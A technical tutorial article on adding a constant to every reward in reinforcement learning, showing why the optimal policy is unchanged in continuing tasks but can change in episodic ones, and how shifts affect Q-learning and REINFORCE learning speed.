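# Adding a constant to every reward in a game: why the best policy stays the same and learning speed changes

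## How an agent learns from rewards in a game

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each move, the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many moves, it adjusts its behaviour to make its total reward as large as possible. Games suit this kind of learning because they have fixed rules, a limited set of moves and results that are easy to turn into numbers.

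The designer of a game chooses its reward values, and the choice is partly arbitrary. A designer who gives 2 points for a good move and 1 for a poor one could have given 12 and 11 instead, and the good move would still be worth one point more. Adding the same constant c, positive or negative, to every reward is called a reward shift, or offset. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is called a rescaling. In a game that never ends, neither change affects which way of playing is best, because a shift gives every way of playing the same bonus and a rescaling keeps their order. Either change can still affect how quickly a given program finds the best way of playing and, in bad cases, whether the program finds it at all.

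### States, moves and returns

*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces this kind of learning problem to three signals between the agent and its environment: states, moves (called actions in most of the literature) and rewards. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the position on a chessboard. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, requires the state to contain everything from the past that matters for the future. A single video frame of a ball in flight doesn't meet this requirement because it doesn't show which way the ball is going, but two consecutive frames come much closer.

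A policy is the rule by which the agent picks a move in each state. It can name one move outright or give each move a probability. To compare policies we need a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and that number is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. Later rewards usually count for less. Writing r₁, r₂, r₃ for the coming rewards and γ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, the return is

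G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps after the first adds about 37% of its value to the return. The return equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on, and most learning methods use this recursive form.

Discounting matters most in continuing tasks, which never end. A reward of 1 on every step would add up to infinity without discounting, but with a discount factor γ it is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) treats γ in such tasks as a setting of the learning method rather than part of the problem. The agent's ultimate goal there is to maximize the average reward per step over a long run.

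Episodic tasks end, as a game of chess or one trip through a maze does. Some problems can be treated as either episodic or continuing, such as moving a cart back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright. An episodic version can give a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls, while a continuing version can give −1 at each fall and 0 the rest of the time. In both versions, the best policy keeps the pole up for as long as possible. The distinction matters for reward shifts because in an episodic task the agent's play may determine how many rewards it receives, and adding a constant to each one can then change which policy is best.

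The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, m) is the expected return from making move m in state s and then following the policy. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. An agent that knew the Q values of optimal play could follow such a policy by picking the move with the largest Q in each state.

### A game with two moves

A very small game shows most of the effects of adding a constant to every reward. The game has one state and two moves, and it never ends. Moving left gives a reward of 1, and moving right gives a reward of 2. The discount factor is 0.99.

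The best policy is obviously to go right every time. Its return is 2 + 0.99 × 2 + 0.99² × 2 and so on, which sums to 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200. So Q(right) = 200. For the other move, suppose the agent goes left once and plays optimally from then on. It collects 1 now and a future worth 200 one step later, so Q(left) = 1 + 0.99 × 200 = 199. (An agent that went left forever would collect only 100, but Q(left) charges for a single wrong move, not for a lifetime of them.)

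One wrong move loses one point, so the Q values of the right and wrong moves differ by exactly one point. An agent starts without the rewards or the Q values and has to learn this difference by playing.

### Learning values: Q-learning

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a general overview of the field, treats value-based and policy-based methods as separate families. Q-learning is the classic value-based method. In its simplest form it keeps a table with one estimate for every pair of state and move. After each move it does the following:

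1. It takes the reward r just received and the new state s′.
2. It looks up the largest estimate among the moves available in s′, multiplies it by γ and adds r. This is the new evidence about what the move was worth.
3. It subtracts the old estimate. The result is the temporal-difference (TD) error.
4. It moves the old estimate by a fraction α of that error, where α is the step size.

In symbols:

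Q(s, m) ← Q(s, m) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, m)]

The term in square brackets is the TD error. When it is positive, the move turned out better than the agent estimated, so the agent raises its estimate.

The agent chooses the move with the highest estimate in the current state. If it always did this, it might never try a move that looked poor early on. A common fix is to make a random move instead with a small probability ε. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes both this method and the update rule.

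Suppose both estimates in the two-move game start at 0 and α = 0.1. If the agent first goes right, the TD error is 2 + 0.99 × 0 − 0 = 2, so the estimate for right rises to 0.2. If it then goes left, the TD error is 1 + 0.99 × 0.2 − 0 = 1.198, so the estimate for left rises to about 0.12. The estimate for right is already higher, although both are far below 200 and 199. They will take a long time to reach those values because each update uses an estimate that is itself far too low. The agent can still choose the better move as long as the estimates are in the correct order.

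A table is impractical for a game with millions of states. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network, which can estimate values for inputs as large as video game frames.

### Learning the policy directly: REINFORCE

Policy-gradient methods skip the comparison of values. They store the policy itself as a set of adjustable numbers θ, and they change those numbers in the direction that they estimate will raise the expected return. The oldest well-known example is REINFORCE. It plays an episode to the end, works out the return G that followed each move, and updates:

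θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ ln π(m | s)

Here π(m | s) is the probability the policy gives move m in state s, and ∇ ln π(m | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make that move more likely. The return sets the size of the step. A large positive return makes the sampled move much more likely, a small one makes it slightly more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

In the two-move game, the policy has one preference number per move. The usual exponential formula (softmax) turns these numbers into probabilities, which depend only on the difference between the two preferences. The game has no end, so we cut it off after a thousand moves. By then, discounting has shrunk the total value of the remaining rewards to less than a hundredth of a point, which is too small to matter.

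The agent starts out equally likely to go left or right. Under this policy, the average reward is 1.5 and the state's value is 150. The average return is therefore 2 + 0.99 × 150 = 150.5 after going right and 149.5 after going left. Both returns are large and positive, so REINFORCE makes whichever move it sampled more likely. With α = 0.001, one sampled move raises that move's probability from 50% to about 54%. The agent learns to prefer right in the long run only because the updates after going right are slightly larger on average than those after going left.

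*Understanding Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) attributes the noise in learning with REINFORCE to unclear credit assignment, since the return combines the effect of one move with the effects of everything that came after it.

Most policy-gradient methods now in use try to reduce this noise with value estimates. An actor-critic method learns a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together, and uses the critic's estimates to calculate how much to change the probability of each move. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an actor-critic method that caps the ratio of a move's new probability to its old one, which limits how much a single update can gain by changing that probability.

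### Adding 10 to both rewards

If the two-move game now gives a reward of 11 for left and 12 for right, going right every time is worth 12/(1 − 0.99) = 1200. Going left once and then right every time is worth 11 + 0.99 × 1200 = 1199.

| | Original rewards | 10 added |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for left, right | 1, 2 | 11, 12 |
| Q(left), Q(right) | 199, 200 | 1199, 1200 |
| Gap between the moves | 1 | 1 |
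| Gap as a share of Q(right) | 0.5% | 0.08% |

Going right is still worth 1 more than going left, but the agent must now detect that difference between values near 1200. If its estimate for right is 0.1% too low and its estimate for left is exact, then in the original game it compares 199.8 for right with 199 for left and correctly goes right. In the shifted game, the same percentage error gives 1198.8 for right against 1199 for left, so the agent wrongly goes left.

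The constant can cause trouble much earlier than that. Suppose we repeat the two Q-learning updates from before with the constant added, keeping the same starting values, step size and order of moves. Going right raises its estimate from 0 to 1.2. Going left then produces a TD error of 11 + 0.99 × 1.2 = 12.188, which raises its estimate to about 1.22, slightly above the estimate for right. An agent that always took the move with the largest estimate would now go left forever, since the estimate for left would keep rising while the one for right stayed the same. Occasional random moves would eventually correct this. One short sequence proves little in general, and if the agent had tried left first and then right, right would have come out ahead in both versions. But the original sequence shows that the constant alone can make the same learner, with the same experience, prefer a different move.

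The constant affects REINFORCE in a different way. When left and right are equally likely, the average returns become 1150.5 for right and 1149.5 for left. The difference between the two pushes hasn't changed, but each push is nearly eight times as strong. One sampled move to the right now raises the probability of right from 50% to 76%, and one sampled move to the left lowers it from 50% to 24%. Subtracting a number called a baseline from the return before the update can remove most of this swing.

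Naik and colleagues explain the problem for value-based learners in general. The agent chooses moves by their relative values, but it has to learn the same constant offset separately for each estimate, and errors in learning the offset can easily hide the differences between moves. The researchers also point out that with a table of values, standard methods that leave the offset in place still converge to the correct answer, so the offset mostly affects learning speed. Neural networks have no such general guarantee, and I expect approximation errors like the 0.1% above to matter more with them.

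The problem can appear even when no one adds a constant to the rewards. In one of Naik and colleagues' examples, a loop of three states gives a reward of 3 once per lap and 0 otherwise, an average of 1 per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.8, the three states have values of 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. With γ = 0.99, the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The gap between the best and worst state is about 2 in both cases, and nearly all of the increase is common to all three states.

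In real games, the gap between moves can also be small relative to their values. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports measurements from Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, after training with double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation. The average state value was about 15, and the average gap between the best and second-best moves was about 0.04, or roughly one part in 375. That ratio falls between those of the original two-move game (one in 200) and the shifted one (one in 1200). According to the paper, when gaps are this narrow, small amounts of noise in the updates can reorder the moves and make the agent's policy switch abruptly.

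## Checking that a shift or rescaling leaves the best policy unchanged

Going right remained the best policy in the two-move game after the designer added 10 to both rewards, because every policy collects the extra 10 equally often. The same argument applies to any game in which the player's choices can't affect the number of rewards. It fails if the player can shorten or prolong the game, and a small constant can then turn the worst route into the best one.

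### Games that never end

Suppose a designer replaces every reward r with a·r + c, where a is above zero. This is a positive affine transformation, a rescaling and a shift together. Any stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on now has the return

G′ = (a·r₁ + c) + γ·(a·r₂ + c) + γ²·(a·r₃ + c) + …

Grouping the terms that contain a and the terms that contain c gives

G′ = a·(r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …) + c·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = a·G + c/(1 − γ)

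This holds for every stream, whatever moves and luck produced it, so it also holds for the average over streams. For any policy, then,

Q′(s, m) = a·Q(s, m) + c/(1 − γ)

and V changes in the same way. The term c/(1 − γ) doesn't depend on the state, the move or the policy. When we subtract the Q values of two moves, it cancels, and the gap between them is a times the old gap. Since a is positive, the move with the largest Q is still the same move in every state.

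With a = 1, c = 10 and γ = 0.99, the formula adds 10/0.01 = 1000 to every value, which matches the two-move game.

*Relative Value Learning* (Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling, 2026) calculates that to raise every value by c, a designer has to add (1 − γ)·c to every reward. This does not change the advantage of each move, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average from the same state.

The result covers the whole ranking of policies, so the policy that was second-best before the change is still second-best after it.

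The multiplier a has to be positive because zero makes all policies tie and a negative number reverses their ranking. With a = −1, the two-move game gives −1 for left and −2 for right, so the best policy is to go left forever, which was the worst under the original rewards.

A change can keep larger rewards larger and still alter which policy is best. Squaring, for example, preserves the order of non-negative rewards. A steady reward of 2 has a higher average than a stream that alternates between 0 and 3, which averages 1.5. After squaring, the averages are 4 and 4.5, so the alternating stream is higher. Reward clipping, which cuts large rewards down to a limit, isn't affine either and can cause the same kind of reversal.

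The proof also assumes that the agent maximizes only the game's rewards. Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. If a designer multiplies the rewards by 10 but doesn't change the bonus's weight, the bonus counts for a tenth as much relative to the rewards, which changes the best policy under SAC's objective.

### Fixed lengths, average rewards and several players

If every episode lasts exactly T steps, the constant adds c·T to each undiscounted return. With discounting it adds

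c·(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = c·(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

Both amounts are the same for every policy. Partway through an episode, we replace T with the number of steps left, which doesn't depend on the agent's next move.

For an agent that maximizes average reward per step in a continuing task, rescaling and shifting the rewards changes a policy's average reward from r(π) to a·r(π) + c, so the policy with the highest average still has the highest average.

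In a game with several players, a best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff while the other players' strategies stay fixed, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which everyone plays a best reply. Adding c to one player's payoff in every outcome shifts the payoffs of all that player's options equally, so the best replies and equilibria don't change. They also stay the same if payoffs are multiplied by a positive constant a, and a and c can differ between players. Tewolde (2021) proves a converse for simultaneous-move games in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*. Among rules that convert payoffs separately for each player and each strategy, only positive affine ones (multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant) preserve the equilibria of every game.

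Some game-playing programs assume that two opponents' payoffs sum to zero, so they calculate the opponent's value by flipping the sign of their own. Adding 1 to every payoff for only one player leaves the equilibria unchanged but makes that calculation wrong.

### Games that a player can shorten or prolong

When the length T of a game depends on how it is played, the added return c·(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) is no longer the same for every policy. It rewards longer games if c is positive and penalizes them if c is negative.

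Suppose a maze gives a reward of −1 per step, a common way to encourage an agent to finish quickly. There is no discounting (γ = 1), and the maze has two exits, one 2 steps away and the other 5. The near exit gives a return of −2 and the far exit −5, so the near exit is best. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, each step gives 0 and both routes have a return of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to leave. If the designer adds 2, each step gives +1 and the far exit becomes better than the near one, with a return of 5 instead of 2. An agent that wanders forever does better still, because its return grows without limit.

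How large a constant can the maze take? Without discounting, a shift gives the longer route an extra c for each additional step. It overturns the order once c exceeds

(return of short route − return of long route) / (extra steps on the long route)

which in the maze is (−2 + 5)/3 = 1. A shift of 0.5 would therefore be safe here. In a real game there may be thousands of routes to compare, and this check is practical only if the designer knows roughly what an extra step costs.

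A negative shift can change the best policy in games where longer episodes earn more reward. If we subtract 2 from every reward in the episodic pole-balancing task, each step gives −1 instead of 1, and the best policy is to drop the pole as soon as possible.

In chess, suppose an agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss at the end of the game, with no discounting. Adding a constant to the final result leaves the best policy unchanged, because every finished game has one result. Adding even 0.01 to the reward for each of the agent's moves can change the best policy, because a loss that takes 250 moves is then worth 1.5, while a win in 40 moves is worth only 1.4.

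Discounting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With γ = 0.99, the bonus adds about 100·c to the return from the start of an episode, whether the episode lasts 1000 or 2000 steps. But near the end, an agent that can either finish now or play for another hundred steps gets about 63·c more for playing on.

Some widely used training tasks depend on this effect. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot receives a reward equal to its forward speed, minus a penalty for large motor commands, plus a constant 1 on every step except the one on which it falls. In the usual episodic version, a fall ends the episode, so the robot loses all the later 1s. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) turned Hopper into a continuing task, in which the robot gets back on its feet after a fall and continues. The constant then made almost no difference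 to the average reward. The robot could maximize that average by diving forward, falling, and diving again, because a dive is faster than a hop. In most runs, the continuing version of SAC reached a higher average reward than the episodic one, but it collected less than 1000 points between resets, which is about what a robot would get for standing still.

Farrahi and Mahmood then removed the constant and added a 500-point penalty for each fall, and the agent learned to hop as well in the continuing version as in the episodic one. The constant in the original Hopper is therefore part of the task's objective, and subtracting it as an arbitrary offset would remove much of the agent's incentive to stay upright.

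### Paying out the constant at the end

For γ below 1, an exact repair is to add c to the rewards after the game ends as well. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a standard convention that treats a finished game as having entered a final state, where it stays forever and collects rewards of 0. Adding c only to the rewards before the end leaves those zeros unchanged, so the shift isn't the same for every reward. If the zeros also become c, every reward shifts equally and the proof for continuing tasks applies.

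Nobody needs to run the game forever to do this. The constants after the end can go into the last reward as a lump sum. The last step gets its own c plus the discounted value of all the later ones:

c + γ·c + γ²·c + … = c/(1 − γ)

The rule is to add c on every step before the last and c/(1 − γ) on the last step. In a game of T steps, the earlier steps contribute c·(1 − γ^(T−1))/(1 − γ) and the last step contributes γ^(T−1)·c/(1 − γ). The total is c/(1 − γ), whatever T is.

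In the earlier maze, with γ = 0.9, the designer shifts the rewards in two ways. The first adds 2 to the reward at every step, including the last. The second uses the repair, which adds 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 to the last reward instead of 2.

| | Near exit (2 steps) | Far exit (5 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Original return | −1.90 | −4.10 |
| 2 added on every step | 1.90 | 4.10 |
| 2 on ordinary steps, 20 on the last | 18.10 | 15.90 |

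The plain shift reverses the order of the two returns. With the repair, both returns are exactly 20 higher than the originals, so the near exit's return is still higher by the original margin.

The lump sum grows as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 1 it would be infinite. If a game has a known maximum of N steps, the last reward can instead include the constants the agent missed by finishing early, so that the added constants total c·N in every episode. That reward depends on how many steps have passed, so the state has to include the step count. It is usually easier not to shift the rewards in an undiscounted game.

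### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a more general theorem about reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards during training to guide it. Shaping can easily go wrong. Klassen's lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle that earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 on each step. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle does better by going back and forth forever than by arriving. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated bicycle, rewarded for riding towards the goal and not punished for riding away, went round in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

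The cure is to charge for moving away as much as the agent earned for moving closer. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for going from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a game that starts in s₀ and ends after T steps in s_T, almost all of these additions cancel. Each state along the way contributes its potential once with a plus sign, when the agent enters it, and once with a minus sign, when the agent leaves. The discounted sum comes to

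γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence its starting state, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. In a game that never ends, the factor γ^T shrinks the other term to zero if the potentials are bounded. In a game that ends, that term remains. *PlatoLTL* (2026), a paper on agents that learn many tasks written in temporal logic, restates the proof and notes that this remaining term depends on the agent's path and would bias the best policy.

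Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that potential left over at the end of a game can change the best policy. In his example, an agent in a state with potential 0 chooses between an ending with reward 0 and potential 1000 and an ending with reward 100 and potential 10. After shaping, the endings are worth 1000·γ and 100 + 10·γ, so the agent prefers the ending with reward 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state a game stops. His earlier proposal, to give no shaping reward on the final step, doesn't work because differences in potential between the states just before the endings can cause the same error.

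The same problem occurs in games with several players. In a two-player coordination game that Grześ analyses, the players' choices lead to a shared payoff of 10, 9 or −10. A large enough potential on the −10 ending creates a new equilibrium in which both players make the choices that lead to it.

A reward shift is the simplest case of shaping. Give every state the same potential, Φ = −c/(1 − γ). Each ordinary step then adds

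−γ·c/(1 − γ) + c/(1 − γ) = c

which is the plain shift. If the final state has potential zero, as Grześ requires, the first term disappears on the last step and the addition is c/(1 − γ). This is the same repair as before. If the final state keeps the common potential, the last step adds only c, and the leftover is −γ^T·c/(1 − γ). That leftover is what made the far exit look better in the maze. When Höftmann and colleagues call constant offsets a special case of potential-based shaping, the description fits episodic games only with this correction at the end. (For a Q-learner, the corrected shift also has the same effect as a change of starting values.)

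The sufficiency half of the theorem says that, for any potential, a policy is optimal with the shaping reward exactly when it is optimal without it. The best achievable Q value in each state falls by Φ(s). According to Klassen, undiscounted games also need a final state that gives no further rewards, has zero potential, and is eventually reached under every policy. When γ = 1, a constant potential adds nothing to the reward on ordinary steps, so it can't produce a shift.

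The necessity half of the result is that any added reward without the potential-based form makes an agent learn a worse policy in some game. Ng and colleagues qualify this with "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process), so it applies when a designer has to choose the addition without knowing how moves lead from state to state. Grześ points out that the earlier proofs use examples with transition probabilities chosen by hand to make the addition fail.

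An addition that isn't potential-based may still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular game, but the designer has to check that game. For example, adding 0.5 to the reward for each step of the undiscounted maze isn't potential-based, but the near exit stays best. Adding a constant to every reward in an undiscounted game of fixed length doesn't change the best policy either.

The added constant also has to stay the same throughout training. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee applies to a potential that doesn't change over time, while many current methods adjust their extra rewards during training.

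### Time limits that are not endings

Training programs often stop a game after a set number of steps and start a new one so that the agent sees a wider range of situations. Whether such a stop counts as an ending matters a great deal when a constant has been added to every reward.

Q-learning bootstraps, meaning that it updates an estimate partly from its estimate for the next state. At a true ending nothing comes next, so the learner uses the reward alone. If it does the same at an artificial cut-off, it treats all future rewards as zero, including the constants added to them.

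Suppose a learner has found the correct values in the two-move game, and training then stops just after a move to the right. In the original game, the correct target is 2 + 0.99 × 200 = 200. If the learner is wrongly programmed to treat the cut-off as the end of the game, it uses 2 as the target and gets a false error of −198. With 10 added to every reward, it uses 12 instead of 1200, so the same programming mistake produces a false error of −1188, which is six times as large.

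In that game the mistake affects both moves equally. In games with more states it may not, because cut-offs can happen more often in some states than in others. Pardo and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends every episode of T steps in its starting state. The game seems to end there with probability 1/T per step, but if the agent always moved away, it would never see the game end there. With a large positive offset, states where cut-offs are common will look much worse than they are.

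The remedy is to keep bootstrapping at cut-offs and stop only at true endings. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as standard practice for methods that learn from stored experience. Pardo and colleagues tested it with PPO on Hopper. Although no training episode lasted more than 200 steps, the agent learned to hop for at least a million steps. They also tried Q-learning in a grid maze with a reward of −1 per step and a cut-off at 200 steps. When the learner treated cut-offs as endings, a larger store of past experience made learning much worse. When it bootstrapped at cut-offs, it learned faster, and the size of the store hardly mattered.

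The lump sum c/(1 − γ) applies only when an episode truly ends. If the episode is cut off early, the bootstrapped estimate already includes the future constants, so adding the lump sum would count them twice.

Some time limits are part of the game, as in a match that lasts five minutes. In such games the agent shouldn't bootstrap at the end, but it needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent earns 1 point for jumping but loses 1 point on every later step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, which an agent without a clock can't learn. A shift makes the clock more important. In an undiscounted game of 1000 steps with 10 added to each reward, the constant contributes 10,000 to the value of a position at the start and 10 to the value of the same position one step from the end. An agent that can't tell these two situations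 apart will learn some average of their values.

### A checklist

1. Confirm that the multiplier is above zero, that the same a and c apply to every reward, and that neither changes during training. If the algorithm adds a bonus of its own, multiply that by a too.
2. Ask whether the agent's play can change the number of rewards it collects. If the game never ends or always lasts equally long, the shift is safe. A rescaling without a shift is safe in either case.
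3. If play does affect the length and γ is below 1, add c/(1 − γ) on the last step in place of c. If γ = 1, avoid the shift unless c is clearly smaller than the cost of an extra step.
4. Look at how the code handles time limits. It should bootstrap at artificial cut-offs and pay the lump sum only at true endings.
5. With several players, give each player one constant that covers all outcomes, and look for code that assumes the payoffs sum to zero.
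6. Test the change on recorded games before training. Take complete games of different lengths from the same starting position and compute their returns under the old and new rewards. The difference between any two new returns should be a times the old difference. If it isn't, the shift is paying for length.

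## Predicting the effect on value estimates

Adding 10 to both rewards in the two-move game raised every Q value by 1000 without changing the best policy, but after two steps of Q-learning the wrong move had the higher estimated value. We can predict the size of such disturbances because, in a game that never ends, adding c to every reward has exactly the same effect on a Q-learner as leaving the rewards alone and lowering all its starting values by c/(1 − γ).

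### A shift acts like a change of starting values

The proof needs only the TD error. Suppose we add c to the reward and some number K to every value estimate. The TD error becomes

(r + c) + γ·[max Q(s′, ·) + K] − [Q(s, m) + K] = (old TD error) + c − (1 − γ)·K

With K = c/(1 − γ), the last two terms cancel and the TD error is the same as before.

Two Q-learners use the same step size and the same random numbers, both for their own random moves and for any chance events in the game. The shifted learner receives r + c on every step and starts with all its estimates at 0. The low-start learner receives the original r and starts with all its estimates at −K. We claim that the shifted learner's estimates always exceed the low-start learner's by exactly K, for every state and move.

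The two learners' estimates differ by K at the start, because 0 is K more than −K. Suppose they still differ by K after some number of steps. In every state, the difference between any two moves' estimates is then the same for both learners, so they make the same move and reach the same next state. By the calculation above, their TD errors are equal. Each learner adds α times that error to the same entry in its table, so the estimates still differ by K. By induction, the estimates always differ by K, and the two learners make the same moves throughout the game.

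In the two-move game with c = 10 and γ = 0.99, K is 1000, so the low-start learner begins at −1000 for both moves and receives the original rewards of 1 and 2. If it first goes right, its TD error is 2 + 0.99 × (−1000) + 1000 = 12, and the estimate for right rises to −998.8. If it then goes left, the TD error is 1 + 0.99 × (−998.8) + 1000 = 12.188, and the estimate for left rises to about −998.78, just above the one for right. As predicted, these TD errors and the wrong preference for left match those that the shifted rewards produced from a start of 0.

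The result is a special case of a theorem about reward shaping. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a Q-learner that receives shaping rewards from a potential Φ with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates for every move in state s. Given the same experience, both change their estimates by the same amounts. They also choose moves with the same probabilities, provided the choice depends only on the differences between a state's Q values. Picking the highest estimate, with or without occasional random moves, meets this condition, as does softmax, but picking moves in proportion to their Q values does not. The proof covers Q-learning, and Wiewiora states that the result extends to other TD methods.

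A constant shift counts as shaping with the potential −K in every state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) uses this to connect Wiewiora's theorem with reward shifts.

A designer who can't avoid adding a constant c to every reward can cancel its effect on learning by starting the value estimates at c/(1 − γ) instead of 0. Learning is then the same, step for step, as learning on the original rewards from estimates of 0.

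### From a table to a network

A deep Q-network has no table entries to lower, so we subtract K from its output instead. Let f(s, m) be the output of a network with adjustable weights w. The shifted learner uses f(s, m) as its estimate, and the low-start learner uses f(s, m) − K, where training does not change K. Both learners start with the same weights.

As long as the weights agree, the estimates differ by K and the TD errors are equal, exactly as with a table. Each learner then changes its weights by

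α · (TD error) · ∇f(s, m)

where ∇f(s, m) is the direction in the weights that raises the output fastest. A fixed constant doesn't affect that direction, so both learners make the same change and their weights agree after the step too. The induction goes through as before.

The argument still holds with most of the usual additions to DQN. A memory of past experience supplies the same stored steps to both learners. Many programs compute the next state's value with an older copy of the network, and the argument holds for them as long as the copy also has K subtracted. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's change according to its recent gradients, receive the same gradients in both cases.

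The constant can also go into the network's output bias, a trainable number that the last layer adds to every output. The gradients don't depend on the bias's current value, so starting it K lower has the same effect as subtracting K outside the network. The effects would differ if the program applied weight decay to the bias, because weight decay pulls large numbers towards zero faster than small ones.

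Actor-critic methods behave the same way in games that never end. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous moves such as motor commands, adjusts its actor in the direction that raises the critic's value fastest, and a constant doesn't change that direction. Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) and SAC keep two critics and use the lower estimate, which falls by K when both critics fall by K. PPO calculates advantages from TD errors, which are equal for the two learners.

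Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, applied the idea to deep networks. They reason that a new network's outputs are close to zero everywhere, so if the optimal values rise by c/(1 − γ), the network starts that much lower relative to its target than it would without the shift. Their argument is approximate and relies partly on pictures. The version with a fixed constant is exact but narrower. It doesn't cover a network that starts low because of different internal weights, since that network would have different gradients from the first update and may not learn in the same way as the shifted learner.

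### Undiscounted games and games that end

The equivalence fails when γ = 1, because K would have to be infinite. The expression c − (1 − γ)·K then equals c, so the shift raises every TD error by c whatever constant we add to the estimates. In an undiscounted game with a fixed number of steps, the two learners' TD errors match again if the low-start learner begins at −c·n in each state with n steps remaining, provided the state includes the number of steps left.

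The equivalence also fails at true endings, where the learner uses a value of 0 for whatever comes next. Neither a shift nor a new starting value changes that 0. Suppose the shifted learner's estimate for the last move is q, so that the low-start learner's estimate for it is q − K. Their TD errors on the last step are

- r + c − q for the shifted learner
- r − (q − K) = r + K − q for the low-start learner

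The second error is larger by K − c, which equals γ·c/(1 − γ). With c = 10 and γ = 0.99 the difference is 990, so the two learners begin to differ the first time a game ends. Adding c/(1 − γ) instead of c to the shifted learner's last reward makes the two errors equal again. The same adjustment keeps the best policy unchanged. Müller and Kudenko point out that Sun and colleagues leave out this condition on terminal states.

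Without the lump sum, adding a constant to every reward in a game that ends changes the true differences in value between states, so it isn't equivalent to changing the starting values. With c = 10 and γ = 0.99, the constant adds about 634 to the value of a state 100 steps from the end, but only about 96 to the value of a state 10 steps from the end. The learner has to learn this difference in addition to what it would have learned from the original rewards.

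Höftmann and colleagues used a critic that estimates only the difference between two states' values, so it has no shared level to learn. Because the value of a finished game is fixed at zero, the difference between it and an unfinished state is minus the unfinished state's value, an absolute number that this critic doesn't have. They therefore rewrote the target in terms of observed rewards and differences between unfinished states. With this critic, PPO scored higher than standard PPO on 30 of 49 Atari games, which suggests that an agent can often do without the absolute level.

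### Why a shared error shrinks slowly

The equivalence means that adding a constant to every reward has the same effect as starting training with the same error in every estimate. In the shifted two-move game, both estimates start about 1200 too low. TD learning is particularly slow to remove this kind of error, as a simplified setting shows.

Take a fixed policy and suppose that, in each sweep, the learner updates every state once using the expected reward and the expected value of the next state, so that chance plays no part. Let e(s) be the error in state s, the estimate minus the true value. Since the true values satisfy the recursive formula for the return exactly, the rewards cancel and each sweep changes the error to

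new e(s) = (1 − α)·e(s) + α·γ·(average of e over the possible next states)

If every state has the same error k, the average on the right is also k, and the sweep multiplies the error by

1 − α + α·γ = 1 − α·(1 − γ)

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.999, and the error takes about 693 sweeps to halve.

Now suppose that there are two states, each equally likely to come next, and that the estimate is 1 too high in one and 1 too low in the other. The errors average to zero over the next states, so each sweep just multiplies both errors by 1 − α = 0.9, and they halve in about 7 sweeps.

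The difference arises because a TD learner updates each estimate toward a target that depends on other estimates. If all the estimates are 1000 too low, each target is 990 too low, and the TD error contains only the remaining 10, or 1% of the mistake. Each update corrects a tenth of that 10.

A discount factor closer to 1 makes the shared error start out larger and shrink more slowly. The table shows both effects for a shift of 10 and a step size of 0.1.

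| Discount factor γ | Shared error from the shift | Sweeps to halve it | Sweeps to reduce it to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 69 | 458 |
| 0.99 | 1000 | 693 | 6,904 |
| 0.999 | 10,000 | 6,931 | about 92,100 |

Q-learning takes a maximum over moves instead of following a fixed policy, but a shared error behaves the same way, because raising all estimates by k raises their maximum by k. Lee (2026), in *Switching-Geometry Analysis of Deflated Q-Value Iteration*, analysed a planning method that uses the rules of the game and replaces every estimate with its full target in each sweep (α = 1). Each sweep then multiplies a shared error by exactly γ, which is also the method's worst-case rate. The error that remains after removing the part common to all estimates shrinks at least as fast in the long run, and faster in some games.

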